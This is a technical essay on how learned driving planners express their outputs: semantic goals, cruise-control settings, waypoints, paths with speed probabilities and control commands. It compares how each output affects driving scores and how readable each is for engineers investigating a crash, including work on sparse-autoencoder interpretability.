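Even with the constraints outside the network, the planner's inputs can also be wrong in rare cases, because it compares its trajectory with a *predicted* trajectory for each other vehicle. In the example above, if the other driver brakes and reaches the crossing point at step 8 instead of step 6, both cars will be there at the same time. Frequent replanning can correct this if there is still time to brake.

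The constraints can also fail when the state estimate is wrong. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must start braking at 3 m/s² immediately. If the vehicle is at the roadside, the car need not brake hard. The two positions are five metres apart, so confusing them is an error of 3.3% relative to the distance. A planner that receives the roadside position when the vehicle is in the lane will obey all its constraints and still drive towards the vehicle.

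They accept that their guarantee covers only planning mistakes, and they set a target of one accident per billion hours for failures that include sensing errors. Sensing must therefore still meet a very low failure rate. This is some progress, because engineers can test sensing on recorded drives. Every change to a driving policy alters what the car encounters, so testing a policy by statistics alone would mean driving the whole distance again after each update.

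### The options graph

The set *D* is large. With eight other vehicles there are 3^8 = 6,561 ways to assign the labels, and seven lateral positions make that 45,927 combinations before the network has chosen a speed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues break the choice into a series of small decisions, which they arrange in an "options graph":

```
approaching the merge, or already in it?
  → stay in lane, change left or change right
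      → if changing: go, push or stay
          → same speed, accelerate or decelerate
              → car 1: g, t or o → car 2: g, t or o → ...
```

A small neural network makes the decision at each node. For a change from lane 2 to lane 3, "go" sets the lateral position to 3 and "stay" leaves it at 2. "Push" sets it to 2.5, so the car drives on the lane marking and tries to open a gap. The nodes that label the other cars share one set of parameters, so the network can handle any number of cars.

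The graph also makes learning easier. At ten decisions per second, a 25-second merge takes about 250 steps, and the noise in the learning signal grows with the number of steps. Once the car has committed to a lane change, episodes of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 steps, are enough to judge how well the software labels the other vehicles. The software doesn't need to decide ten times a second whether to change lanes. Deciding once a second reduces the 250 steps to 25.

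Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors say interpretability is an immediate benefit. An engineer could read in the log that the car was in the merge area, chose to change left, pushed, held its speed, gave way to car 1 and took the right of way from car 2. If the manoeuvre went wrong, the engineer could find the decision that caused it, but still wouldn't know the reason for that decision, because each node is a network with three hidden layers.

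The demonstration used a "double merge", where two streams of traffic join from the left and the right and many cars have to cross to the other side before the roads split again. Each simulated car received the position, speed and heading of every car within 100 metres. It also received the side it had to end up on when it was 300 metres from the merge.

Training began with recordings of human drivers, which did not include the drivers' intentions. The software could infer right-of-way labels afterwards from where the driver ended up relative to each other car. Most other nodes could not be labelled this way, so the researchers adjusted the whole graph to maximize the probability of the driver's actual trajectory. They then improved the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. One group of simulated cars learned while the other drove with a fixed policy, and the groups swapped roles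 over ten rounds.

The published results are videos. The paper gives no success rate, collision count or comparison with another method, and the simulator, planner and recordings were proprietary. Its authors call the work "a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment". It shows that the parts can work together, but not whether the learned choices were better than hand-written rules.

### Goals set relative to other cars

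The 2017 paper is better known for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules about which car would be to blame for a collision, including a minimum distance to the car in front. It also offers a longer list of driving goals, the "semantic action space". Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues compare these goals to a father telling a new driver to follow the car in front or overtake the one on the left, without mentioning metres or accelerations.

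A lateral goal is one of four positions in one of up to four lanes, which gives up to 16 lateral goals. A longitudinal goal can refer to another car, for example "behind car 3, at its speed, two seconds back". There are 48 goals of this kind, from eight relevant cars, a place ahead of or behind each, and three distances. Ten target speeds and up to two speed limits at fixed places, such as zero at a stop line, bring the longitudinal goals to 60. The car can pursue a goal at one of three levels of aggressiveness, each with its own maximum acceleration, and can time its sideways and forward movements in five ways, which makes 15 combinations. This gives 16 × 60 × 15 = 14,400 actions, which the paper rounds to 10^4.

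A goal set relative to another vehicle stays useful when that vehicle changes speed. If a van ahead brakes, the controller can sensibly keep the goal "two seconds behind the van", but it must immediately replace a goal of "90 km/h".

The list also makes the planner's search much smaller. A planner that works with accelerations might test ten sideways and ten forward values at every step, which gives 100^*T* sequences for *T* steps. At ten steps per second, that is 10^20 sequences for one second of driving and 10^200 for ten. With semantic actions, a formula turns each goal into a complete trajectory, so the planner compares about 10^4 trajectories regardless of how far ahead it plans. It repeats the comparison every tenth of a second because other drivers may not react as predicted.

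Semantic actions are also easier to learn from. If a car on an empty road has to leave at an exit 200 metres away, starting to move over now or a tenth of a second later makes almost no difference to the outcome, and errors in the network's estimate can easily exceed that difference. The outcomes of "move to the exit lane" and "stay in this lane" differ greatly.

This design relies less on learning than the 2016 one. The software builds a trajectory for each goal, rules out any that break the safety rules, and chooses the goal whose trajectory has the highest average reward. The authors report that this usually works well, but it fails when the benefit comes after the trajectory ends. For example, a car may have time to overtake a slow truck and get back for its exit, but the overtaking trajectory ends before the return, so its average doesn't include the exit. For such cases they propose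 a learned score that takes later goals into account.

They argue that the list covers every short-term movement a car will need, because only position and speed matter on an empty road, and in traffic the rest is negotiation with other cars. This is plausible for motorways, but they didn't test it. If a car slows down because a child is standing at the kerb, the goal on the list is a lower target speed, so the log would record the speed but not the child.

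Some learned planners set quantities that have no such everyday meaning. Li, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Abstractive Neural Controller*, use a target *g* that moves along the centre of the lane, and a fixed law for how the car's position *y* follows it:

```
acceleration = α × (β × (g − y) − velocity)
```

The network chooses *α* and *β*, which determine how aggressively the car approaches the target. If *β* is a quarter of *α*, the car approaches as fast as it can without overshooting. An engineer can use the two numbers to calculate how the car will respond to a given target. But the engineer can't tell from them whether the car is giving way to anyone, and the planner's internal states have no names that would help.

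### Speed and gap settings on a public motorway

Adaptive cruise control already provides an interface for driving goals. The driver chooses a speed and a gap, and the car holds the speed on an open road or the gap behind a slower vehicle. A learned controller can change the same two settings electronically.

A research consortium named CIRCLES used this interface in November 2022, when it put 100 partially automated cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. Its aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic slows and restarts without any obstacle. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe the system. On the Nissan Rogues and Cadillac XT5s the controllers adjusted the settings of the factory cruise control, and on the Toyota RAV4s they requested accelerations. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024),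 in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, developed learned controllers of both kinds for the test. (Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022), which gives the dates as 14 to 18 November, describes all 100 cars as Nissan Rogues. The engineers' own list of three models is more likely to be right.)

A central server sent each car a target speed. Its "Speed Planner" combined commercial data, about three minutes old, on average traffic speeds with reports the fleet sent every second. In three minutes a car at 90 km/h covers 4.5 kilometres, most of the four-mile (6.4-kilometre) test section. The target could be badly out of date, so the onboard controller treated it as advice and weighed it against the car's own sensor readings.

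Leaving the factory cruise control in charge had a large practical advantage, because its safety functions kept working and it already responded to cars that cut in. On the Toyotas, the acceleration requests replaced the car's own, including those from its safety systems, so Lee and his co-authors had to add a safety layer and a separate routine for recovering after another car cut in.

In the simulated controller of Lichtlé and colleagues, the network requests an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s², which rules can override. If the time to a collision falls to six seconds, one rule replaces the request with braking at 3 m/s². For caution, the rule calculates this time using a speed somewhat higher than the car's real one, so two cars both travelling at 30 m/s must stay at least 30 metres apart. Another rule makes the car accelerate when the gap grows too large.

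The cruise-control settings are easy to read, but it is harder to predict from them how the car will move. A car set to 100 km/h behind a lorry doing 60 km/h will settle at 60. How quickly it gets there depends on the manufacturer's software, which is a trade secret and differs between models. Lee and colleagues fitted a simplified model of cruise control to measurements from a Nissan Leaf and assumed that it was close enough for the other cars. They therefore had to estimate the effect of their settings, whereas anyone can use *DeepDriving*'s published speed law to calculate how a changed input affects the target speed. The factory software also responds more slowly than it would to a direct acceleration request, which probably limits how finely a controller can smooth a traffic wave.

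In simulation, the fuel savings depended heavily on the traffic. Lichtlé and colleagues replayed recorded drives from I-24 with an acceleration controller in 4% of the cars. Fuel economy across all the traffic improved by more than 15% on drives with many stop-and-go waves. Jang and colleagues simulated a bottleneck with five learned controllers and two versions of the Speed Planner, and found improvements of 0.9% to 8.2%. A controller for low speeds did best, which makes sense because waves form mostly in slow, dense traffic.

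The effect on traffic flow was less consistent. With the learned controllers, 9 to 15% more vehicles got through the bottleneck. In the replayed drives, the automated cars left longer gaps and fewer vehicles got through, although the reduction was smaller when the simulation allowed other drivers to change lanes and fill the gaps.

None of these percentages was measured in traffic on I-24. The effect is hard to measure on a public road because nobody can rerun the same morning without the 100 cars. The comparison is easier on a closed track. Jang and her co-authors cite an earlier experiment in which 21 people drove round a ring until waves formed, and one car then switched to a hand-written rule that set its target speed. Variation in speed fell by 50 to 80% and fuel consumption by 20 to 40%. So a well-chosen target speed in a single car can smooth real traffic, at least where other drivers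 can't overtake that car.

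## Networks that output a path or trajectory

Mobileye's planner converted the goals output by a network into ten future positions by minimising a hand-written objective function. In many newer systems, the network outputs the future positions directly, and engineers write only the controller that follows them.

### From waypoints to steering and pedals

A network can output a trajectory as a list of waypoints a fixed time apart. Each waypoint is a position relative to the car, such as 8 metres ahead and 0.4 metres to the left. A controller then uses the direction of the waypoints to steer and their spacing to set the speed.

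Successive waypoints at 4 Hz are a quarter of a second apart, so if two of them are 2 metres apart, the target speed is 2 / 0.25 = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. For steering, the controller aims at a point further along the path and measures its angle from the car's heading. A point 10 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left is at arctan(1/10), or 5.7 degrees to the left. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) uses eight waypoints at 4 Hz and takes the speed from the distance between the third and the fourth.

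Feedback routines then turn the target speed and angle into commands. *Trajectory-guided Control Prediction for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2022) uses two PID controllers in its system, TCP. A PID controller adds up three terms, based on the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing, each multiplied by a gain that an engineer sets. In TCP's speed controller, the gain on the current error is 5, so when the car is 0.2 m/s too slow, that term alone produces a throttle command of 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is full throttle unless the software limits it. TCP's waypoints are half a second apart, so an extra 10 centimetres between two of them is enough to produce this command.

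The feedback controller's gains affect how well the car drives, even if the network stays the same. *Tuning the feedback controller gains is a simple way to improve autonomous driving performance* (2024) reports that TCP drives better with its first gain raised from 5 to 11 and its second cut from 0.5 to 0.1.

### Training on mistakes no driver made

A trajectory also gives engineers more ways to train the network. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a planner built at Waymo, a self-driving car company. A separate perception system draws the surroundings from above, with lanes, traffic lights, the intended route and a box for every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. The network takes this drawing and outputs ten positions, 0.2 seconds apart, each with a heading and a speed. Another program then works out the steering and braking for the particular vehicle. ChauffeurNet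 is not an end-to-end model, because the perception system is separate.

The network was first trained to imitate about 60 days of real driving. The recordings contained few examples of a car getting back to its lane after drifting. In 20 simulated runs that began off-centre before a bend, the network never recovered.

To supply the missing examples, Bansal et al. altered recorded trajectories. They moved the car up to half a metre along and across the road, turned it by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from there back to the original end point. They discarded curves that were too sharp to drive. They gave the altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones so that the network would not learn to swerve.

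ChauffeurNet argues that training examples of a car returning to its path after being displaced would be difficult to create with camera images or control commands. A camera image would have to show the street from a place the camera never was, and a command label would have to contain the steering that brings that particular car back. With a top-down drawing, the software only has to redraw the scene and fit a curve back to the original path.

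The readable output also made it possible to penalise collisions directly. For each future moment the network outputs a map of the probability, *B*, that its own car covers each cell of the drawing. The collision loss is

```
L = (1 / WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)
```

where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the map, and *Obj* is 1 in cells that another road user occupies and 0 elsewhere. A second loss does the same with cells that are not road. A steering angle says nothing about which cells the car will cover, so with control commands engineers would first have to simulate the car's motion.

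Human recordings contain no collisions, so on those examples the collision loss has little effect once the network stays close to the recorded path. The altered trajectories help here too, because some of them run into parked cars or over kerbs. But on those examples, the imitation loss trains the network to copy a trajectory that the collision loss penalises. To reduce this conflict, Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight of the imitation loss and, separately, switching it off for a random half of the examples.

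The table shows how often each version succeeded in simulation, with 20 runs per situation.

| Training | Passes a parked car | Recovers its lane | Slows for a slow car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Altered trajectories added | 55% | 50% | 95% |
| Losses for collisions, leaving the road and similar errors added | 40% | 50% | 95% |
| The same, with imitation at half weight | 55% | 100% | 100% |
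| The same, with imitation off for half the examples | 90% | 100% | 85% |

Each run accounts for five percentage points, so the smaller differences mean little. The altered trajectories clearly helped. The extra losses didn't help until training put less weight on imitation, and then the network recovered in every run. The last version was the best at passing parked cars but was sometimes too aggressive, and in two runs it grazed the left edge of the road while trying to pass the slow car.

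On 10,000 recorded examples, the version trained only to imitate had smaller position errors than the final version, although it drove far worse. Choosing between them by open-loop error would have meant choosing the worse network. Waymo also used the final version to drive a real car through turns and stop signs, and published videos of these drives but no failure rates.

### Trajectories against control commands

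Wu and colleagues compared the two outputs by training two networks for the CARLA simulator that differed only in their final layers and the corresponding training loss. One network output control commands, and the other output four waypoints for the PID controllers. The main measure in CARLA is the driving score, the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or traffic offence.

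The control network scored 32.5 and the trajectory network 28.3. With variations of two to three points between runs, that is a small lead. The types of failure differed much more:

| Events per kilometre | Control | Share in turns | Trajectory | Share in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle | 1.25 | 51% | 0.85 | 39% |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.23 | 10% | 0.77 | 64% |
| Leaving the road | 0.59 | 46% | 0.74 | 63% |
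| Getting blocked | 0.41 | 50% | 0.77 | 64% |

The trajectory network did worse than the control network mostly in turns. Multiplying each network's rate of collisions with fixed objects by the share that happened in turns gives 0.49 per kilometre for the trajectory network and 0.02 for the control network. Outside turns, the trajectory network had 0.28 and the control network 0.21, and the trajectory network left the road slightly less often than the control network.

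Wu and colleagues think the simple PID controllers probably followed the trajectory badly in turns, and the later gains from retuning the speed controller make that plausible. But the trajectory itself may also have been wrong, as Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger show in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023). TCP receives the coordinates of target points on its route, which are about 30 metres apart in CARLA. In one of their examples, the next target point lay beyond a turn and TCP's waypoints headed straight for it, so even a controller that followed them exactly would have steered the car into the opposing lane.

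The trajectory network may have hit fewer vehicles for two reasons. According to Wu and colleagues, a network that outputs only the current command tends to react late, whereas a trajectory covers the next two seconds. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that waypoints make the car slow down when the network is uncertain, and they later tested this.

TCP combines both outputs in one network. Wu and colleagues added its parts one at a time:

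| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Control only | 32.5 |
| Trajectory added as a training task | 35.0 |
| Commands for future moments also predicted | 42.9 |
| Trajectory used to choose relevant parts of the image | 46.1 |
| Commands from both outputs averaged | 57.0 |

In the first four versions, only the control output drove the car. Learning trajectories as an extra task added 2.5 points, about as much as results varied between runs. Averaging the control output's commands with those from the trajectory added nearly 11 points. Collisions with vehicles fell from 0.90 to 0.37 per kilometre, and road departures fell from 0.54 to 0.14.

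The average depends on whether the car is turning, which the software infers from the last second of steering. In a turn, the control output gets a weight of 0.7 and the trajectory 0.3. Otherwise the weights are swapped. This rule is based on the idea that each output is better in one situation, but the evidence for it is weak. Wu and colleagues got comparable results when they reversed the weights, and poor results when they relied entirely on the supposedly better output. Averaging the commands of two separately trained networks also gave 45.0, well above either alone. Much of the gain may simply come from combining two imperfect controllers.

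Wu and colleagues' single-network version scored 69.7 in CARLA's public ranking. Their combination of two networks scored 75.1 with a single camera and ranked first in May 2022. The best earlier entry scored 61.8 with four cameras and a lidar.

Averaging makes the trajectory less useful to someone reading it. If the trajectory calls for a steering value of 0.2 in a turn and the control output is 0.6, the car steers at 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48 and doesn't follow the displayed path. In the ranked version, the trajectory had zero weight in turns, which made it close to a side output there, although it still influenced which parts of the image the control branch used.

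### What the spacing conceals

A list of waypoints combines two decisions, where to go and how fast. Often the route is clear but the speed is uncertain. For example, a car approaching a green light will go straight on, but it may have to stop if the light changes.

Jaeger and colleagues examined TransFuser, an end-to-end model that outputs waypoints from a camera and a lidar. Its training data came from a program that drove at one of four target speeds: 29 km/h normally, 18 at junctions, 7 near pedestrians, and 0. The speeds they calculated from TransFuser's waypoints covered the whole range from 0 to 29 km/h. At one green light, the waypoints gave a target speed of 20.5 km/h, which the training program never chose. The network could output only one trajectory, and that trajectory was a compromise between driving on and slowing down.

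An engineer who reads 20.5 km/h in the log can't tell whether it is a confident prediction of a moderate speed or a compromise between two very different ones. A compromise can still be useful. In another example, the car could stop in time when a cyclist cut across its path because it had already slowed to 12.6 km/h.

To separate the choice of path from the choice of speed, Jaeger and colleagues trained the network to output a path with points at fixed distances and, separately, a probability for each of four speeds. They tried setting the target speed to either the most likely speed or the probability-weighted average. If the network assigns 60% to 29 km/h and 40% to 0 km/h, the first method gives 29 km/h and the second gives 0.6 × 29 + 0.4 × 0 = 17.4 km/h.

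| Output | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per km | Collisions with fixed objects per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoints | 49 ± 8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Path, likeliest speed | 40 ± 1 | 1.25 | 0.03 |
| Path, weighted speed | 50 ± 3 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

Choosing the most likely speed led to far more vehicle collisions than using the weighted average. This supports the idea that waypoints avoid vehicles partly by slowing the car when the network is uncertain. The weighted version also slows down, but the log contains the probabilities, so an engineer can see why. Its driving score was no better than that of waypoints, but it steered more accurately, with a fifth as many collisions with fixed objects.

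TransFuser++ adopted the separate path and raised the best score on Longest6, a set of CARLA routes, from 58 to 69. The path accounts for little of that gain. In development tests, five changes raised the score from 39 to 60, and the separate path contributed one point. The rest came from a better way of passing spatial information to the planning layers, training examples with a shifted camera, longer training in two stages, and three times as much data.

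(Jaeger and colleagues consider shifted examples harder to implement with waypoints than with control commands, which is the opposite of Waymo's argument. The difference in input explains some of this. Their network needed camera images, so they put a second, randomly moving camera in the simulator and converted the labels to its position.)

The test conditions favoured a simple path. Every car drove slower than 35 km/h and no fixed obstacles blocked the lanes, so there was rarely more than one sensible route. On the motorway behind the slow van, the path would be uncertain, because the car could stay in lane or pass.

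### Path, waypoints or both

PlanT 2.0 is a more recent and harder test. Like ChauffeurNet, it is not an end-to-end model. The simulator gives it the exact positions of other road users, so errors in perception do not affect the comparison. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested three outputs:

- eight waypoints for both steering and speed
- a path of 20 evenly spaced points, with probabilities for the target speed
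- the same kind of path for steering, with eight waypoints for speed

They combined each with three ways of generating the points, and trained every combination three times. The test used 20 CARLA routes averaging 12.4 kilometres. The scores are driving scores, adjusted because the usual formula penalises long routes too heavily.

| How the network generates the points | Waypoints | Path + speed probabilities | Path + waypoints |
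|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, from one summary of the scene | 7.4 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| One after another, with separate information for each | 11.3 | 10.2 | 24.0 |
| With a simple linear layer | 8.1 | 21.3 | 28.6 |
| Average | 8.9 | 17.8 | 24.2 |

Waypoints alone did badly with every method. With the linear layer, adding a separate path and speed probabilities reduced the rate of vehicle collisions from 0.95 to 0.59. Using waypoints for speed reduced it further, to 0.40. Gerstenecker and colleagues think waypoints help because they describe how the speed should change over the next two seconds, so the car can respond earlier and more smoothly. The hand-written program that produced the training data scored 61.6, more than twice as much as the best version.

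The path's advantage probably comes partly from images recorded while the car is stationary or moving slowly. If a recorded car waits at a red light for the next two seconds, its eight future positions are all the same point. The label doesn't show whether the road ahead is straight or bends left, so the network learns nothing about steering from that image. Points at fixed distances along the route still show the bend. The training signal from future positions is also weaker at low speed, because eight waypoints at 4 Hz cover only 2 metres of road at 1 m/s, compared with 16 metres at 8 m/s.

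The controller has the same problem while driving. When all the waypoints are in one place, they don't define a direction, so engineers need an extra rule for steering. With a separate path, the controller can steer towards a distant point even as the car starts moving.

Waypoints also don't distinguish a car's target speed from the speed it will have shortly. The third and fourth waypoints are 0.75 and 1 second ahead. If a car starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s², its average speed between those two moments is 1.75 m/s. The controller will use this as the target speed, about 6 km/h, even if the car is accelerating to 50 km/h. Gerstenecker and colleagues warn that the car may then accelerate too little. A more advanced controller could follow the whole predicted motion, but the prediction would still include the acceleration of the car in the training data, which a heavier vehicle might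 not be able to match.

A more dangerous case involved a pedestrian crossing the road. PlanT 2.0 does not receive the car's own speed as input. Raising the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h moved its predicted stopping point closer to the pedestrian. The network had apparently learned to associate a higher limit with a faster car and a longer braking distance. A car moving slowly might therefore stop braking, or even speed up, to match that pattern.

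The path could also mislead people about why the network chose it. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved some roadworks from the car's lane to the opposite lane, the path still swerved as if the car's lane were blocked. When they removed the cones and left the warning sign, the path went straight into the obstacle. Someone watching an ordinary test run would have seen a sensible detour and assumed that the network had recognised a blocked lane. The researchers found the mistake by changing the inputs, but other methods for finding such causes involve examining the network's internals.

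### How common trajectories are now

Guan and colleagues' survey of planning lists 20 representative methods and groups of methods from 2016 to 2026. Only two output control commands alone, and the more recent is from 2018. The other 18 produce waypoints, a trajectory or another kind of plan, and a few also output control commands. A survey of planning probably favours trajectories in its selection, but the shift away from outputting only control commands since 2018 is clear.

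Researchers may design networks to output trajectories because this improves driving, but Guan and colleagues point out that trajectories are also easier to evaluate. A benchmark can measure a trajectory's distance from a recorded drive, its progress and its collisions, and software can apply similar checks while the car is moving. Steering commands are harder to compare on recorded data. As more benchmarks score trajectories, researchers have more reason to output them.

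Newer planners often produce several candidate trajectories or assign a probability to each candidate. Driving on and stopping can then be separate candidates, so the planner does not have to output a compromise between them. But the software has to choose one, and Guan and colleagues note that a plausible candidate may be unsafe. To understand the car's decision, an engineer needs to see the rejected candidates and their scores as well as the chosen trajectory.

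### The most readable output and the best driver

The easiest of these outputs to read is a path and, separately, a probability for each target speed. The path shows where the car is headed even when it is stationary, and the probabilities show when the network is undecided about speed. Networks with this output drove about as well as networks that output waypoints in Jaeger and colleagues' tests, and their average score was about twice as high in Gerstenecker and colleagues' tests.

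In the PlanT 2.0 tests, a path with waypoints for speed had the best average score. The waypoints are harder to interpret than speed probabilities, which scored nearly as well. The order could change with more training runs, since the speed probabilities scored slightly higher with one of the three generation methods and some combinations varied by up to ten points between runs.

None of these experiments compared control commands with a separate path. Wu and colleagues compared the commands with plain waypoints, the weakest output in the PlanT 2.0 tests, and the control network led by only four points. A separate path might have closed that gap, especially in turns, where most of the trajectory network's failures occurred.

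## What engineers and investigators can read from the outputs

Driving scores don't show how useful an output is after something has gone wrong. Suppose an investigator has to find out why a car braked late. The car was travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when it came up behind a van that had broken down in its lane. Its engineers had designed it to start braking 60 metres away, which requires a deceleration of 3.3 m/s². Instead it started at 35 metres, had to brake at almost 6 m/s² and stopped just behind the van.

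### One late stop, three kinds of log

First, suppose the network outputs an estimate of the distance to the van, and a hand-written controller brakes when that estimate falls to 60 metres. The table shows two possible logs of the same late stop.

| Time | Gap measured by lidar | Estimated gap, log A | Estimated gap, log B | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 s | 60 m | 85 m | 61 m | Off |
| 0.50 s | 50 m | 75 m | 51 m | Off |
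| 1.00 s | 40 m | 65 m | 41 m | Off |
| 1.25 s | 35 m | 60 m | 36 m | On |

In log A the network overestimated the gap by 25 metres and the controller braked when its rule required, so the fault is in the sensing. In log B the estimates were right to within a metre, but the car didn't brake until 1.2 seconds after the estimate had passed 60 metres. That fault is in the controller or, if the controller sent the command on time, in the brakes. If the estimates were correct but the programmers had written 35 metres instead of 60 into the rule, the fault would be in the specification, even though every component followed it.

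The engineer can confirm the diagnosis by feeding the lidar distances into the same controller. If the controller then brakes at 60 metres, the network's estimates caused the delay. Tampuu and colleagues consider this ability to trace an error to its source, such as a misdetection, a major advantage of modular systems.

The comparison needs an independent measurement, such as one from lidar, which many cars lack. It also needs accurate clocks, because at 20 m/s a difference of a tenth of a second between two clocks produces a false error of two metres.

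Now suppose the network outputs a four-second trajectory. The planned positions extended 80 metres ahead, through the van, until the gap had shrunk to 35 metres. The downstream controller followed them accurately, so the engineer can rule out the controller as the cause. If the trajectory had slowed down in time but the car hadn't, the controller or the brakes would be at fault. But the log doesn't show why the network planned to drive on. It may have missed the van, placed it in the next lane or treated it as a moving vehicle.

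If the network outputs control commands, the log contains a brake value of zero until 35 metres and a high value after that. The engineer can check whether the brakes responded to these commands. The sensing, the decision and the planned motion are all inside the network, and the log doesn't separate them.

With any of these outputs, an engineer who has the network and the recorded images can rerun the scene with changes, such as erasing the van. People outside the company usually have neither.

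### What the rules make manufacturers record

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway while the driver stays ready to take over. It requires a recorder that stores events including switching the system on or off, a request for the driver to take over, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a severe failure. Each entry has a date, a time in seconds and, where it applies, a reason such as a system failure.

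After the late stop, the recorder would show that the system was on. It would probably also show an emergency manoeuvre, because the car braked so hard. It need not contain an estimated gap, a planned trajectory or a brake command, so an investigator could not tell log A from log B. The regulation does not require readable intermediate quantities, either in the recorder or in the design of the network. (The UN's work on a broader regulation for automated driving systems is separate, and the list in No. 157 is no guide to what that one requires.)

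### A correct value can rest on the wrong cue

Even a full log of distances records only the network's estimates, not which image features it used to make them. Suppose the network has learned to judge distance by how low a vehicle appears in the image. For a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the point where the tyres of a van 30 metres ahead touch the ground is 2.9 degrees below the horizon. This angle increases as the van gets nearer, so the estimates will be accurate on flat roads.

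If the car's nose dips by one degree, the van appears one degree higher in the picture. A network that relied only on the van's height in the picture would then estimate its distance as 46 metres. Cars dip when they brake, so the error would appear when the distance matters most. Thousands of correct readings at steady speed would not have revealed the problem.

The example is invented, but *Driving the Wrong Way*, by Motzkus and Bernhard, reports a similar misplaced cue in a real driving model. The model, GTRS, gives each candidate trajectory separate scores for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. A car close ahead influenced the traffic-light score, probably because queues often form at traffic lights, so cars close ahead and traffic lights occur together in the training data. The score may be accurate in a queue but less reliable for the first car at a red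 light.

### Breaking the network's state into concepts

To find such cues, Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder. Just before GTRS scores a trajectory, its internal state is a list of numbers, *x*. People can't easily read these numbers, because each one usually responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that converts *x* into another list, *z*, and back:

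```
z = E(x), keeping only the k largest entries
training minimises ‖x − D z‖²
```

*E* is the learned encoder, and *D* is a learned table that turns each entry of *z* back into a pattern in *x*. Since only *k* entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to stand for something more specific, such as a car ahead. The main test used a version with 256 features, at most 64 of them active at once.

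The autoencoder's features have no predefined meanings, so the researchers looked at the images that activated each feature most strongly. They also grouped features that were active in the same scenes. Several features responded to a car ahead, with differences depending on its distance, type and colour. To measure a feature's influence, the researchers replaced its value with its average over the dataset and recorded how much each score changed.

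This could help explain the late stop. If the "car ahead" features were inactive, the network probably did not detect the van. If they were active but barely lowered the score for driving on, the problem would lie in the scoring. In GTRS, these features influenced the collision scores much more for trajectories likely to hit the car in front, as they should.

The method can also show which inputs a network doesn't use. In a second model, iPAD, removing the rear camera's image changed none of the features, so an investigator can rule out the rear view as a cause instead of spending a long time studying it.

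Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three features that appeared to worsen several scores. They tested the result on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark.

| NAVSIM score | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

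The car planned more cautiously, and the overall score rose by almost 0.1. Part of this gain offset a loss caused by the autoencoder. Although the autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the network's state, inserting it had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496. The gain over the original model was 0.069.

Even that gain is hard to attribute to better understanding. A larger autoencoder with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, so replacing the network's state with an approximation can by itself raise the score by 0.028. The paper doesn't include a comparison with switching off three other features or explain what the three chosen features represent. The researchers picked them for their effect on the scores, so the test shows that the features influence the plan, but not that knowing their meaning helped to find a fault.

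### Editing images and features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applies the same tool to a smaller model that Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues built for the purpose. The model receives one front-camera image, the car's motion over the past four seconds, and a route instruction of left, right or straight. It proposes 50 trajectories and picks the one it predicts will be closest to what the human driver did. The autoencoder has 384 features, of which at most 24 are active.

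Features that were often active together formed four groups. One was most active in slow driving straight ahead, one in fast driving straight ahead, and the other two in left and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group identified the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy. Because the instruction and the car's speed are both inputs to the model, this shows that the network preserves the information in a recognisable form, but not that it inferred the direction of the road.

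Gagvani and colleagues tested how much the features depend on the camera. They ran each of 9,000 images with every combination of the three route instructions and two motion histories, one stationary and one moving at about 6 m/s. The instruction, the history and the combination of the two accounted for 67% of the variation in the features. The image alone accounted for 14%, and its combination with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. Investigators therefore can't assume that an active feature reflects what the camera shows, because it may be active due to the route instruction.

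The next test changed only the image. Software edited 615 of 1,000 scenes, for example by turning a green light red or adding a pedestrian or a stop sign. In one scene, turning the light from green to red switched the chosen trajectory from driving on to stopping, and a small set of features responded strongly.

A feature that reacts to a red light does not necessarily make the car brake. To check, the researchers increased one feature at a time and measured the planned braking. If adding a red light raises a feature, increasing that feature by hand should produce more braking. Braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the added light and its effect on braking was only 0.172, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other.

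Some individual features worked much better. Increasing feature 137 led to more braking in all 64 scenes tested. However, the feature belongs to the group associated with fast driving straight ahead, so someone naming it from that group's most typical scenes would probably not have called it a braking feature.

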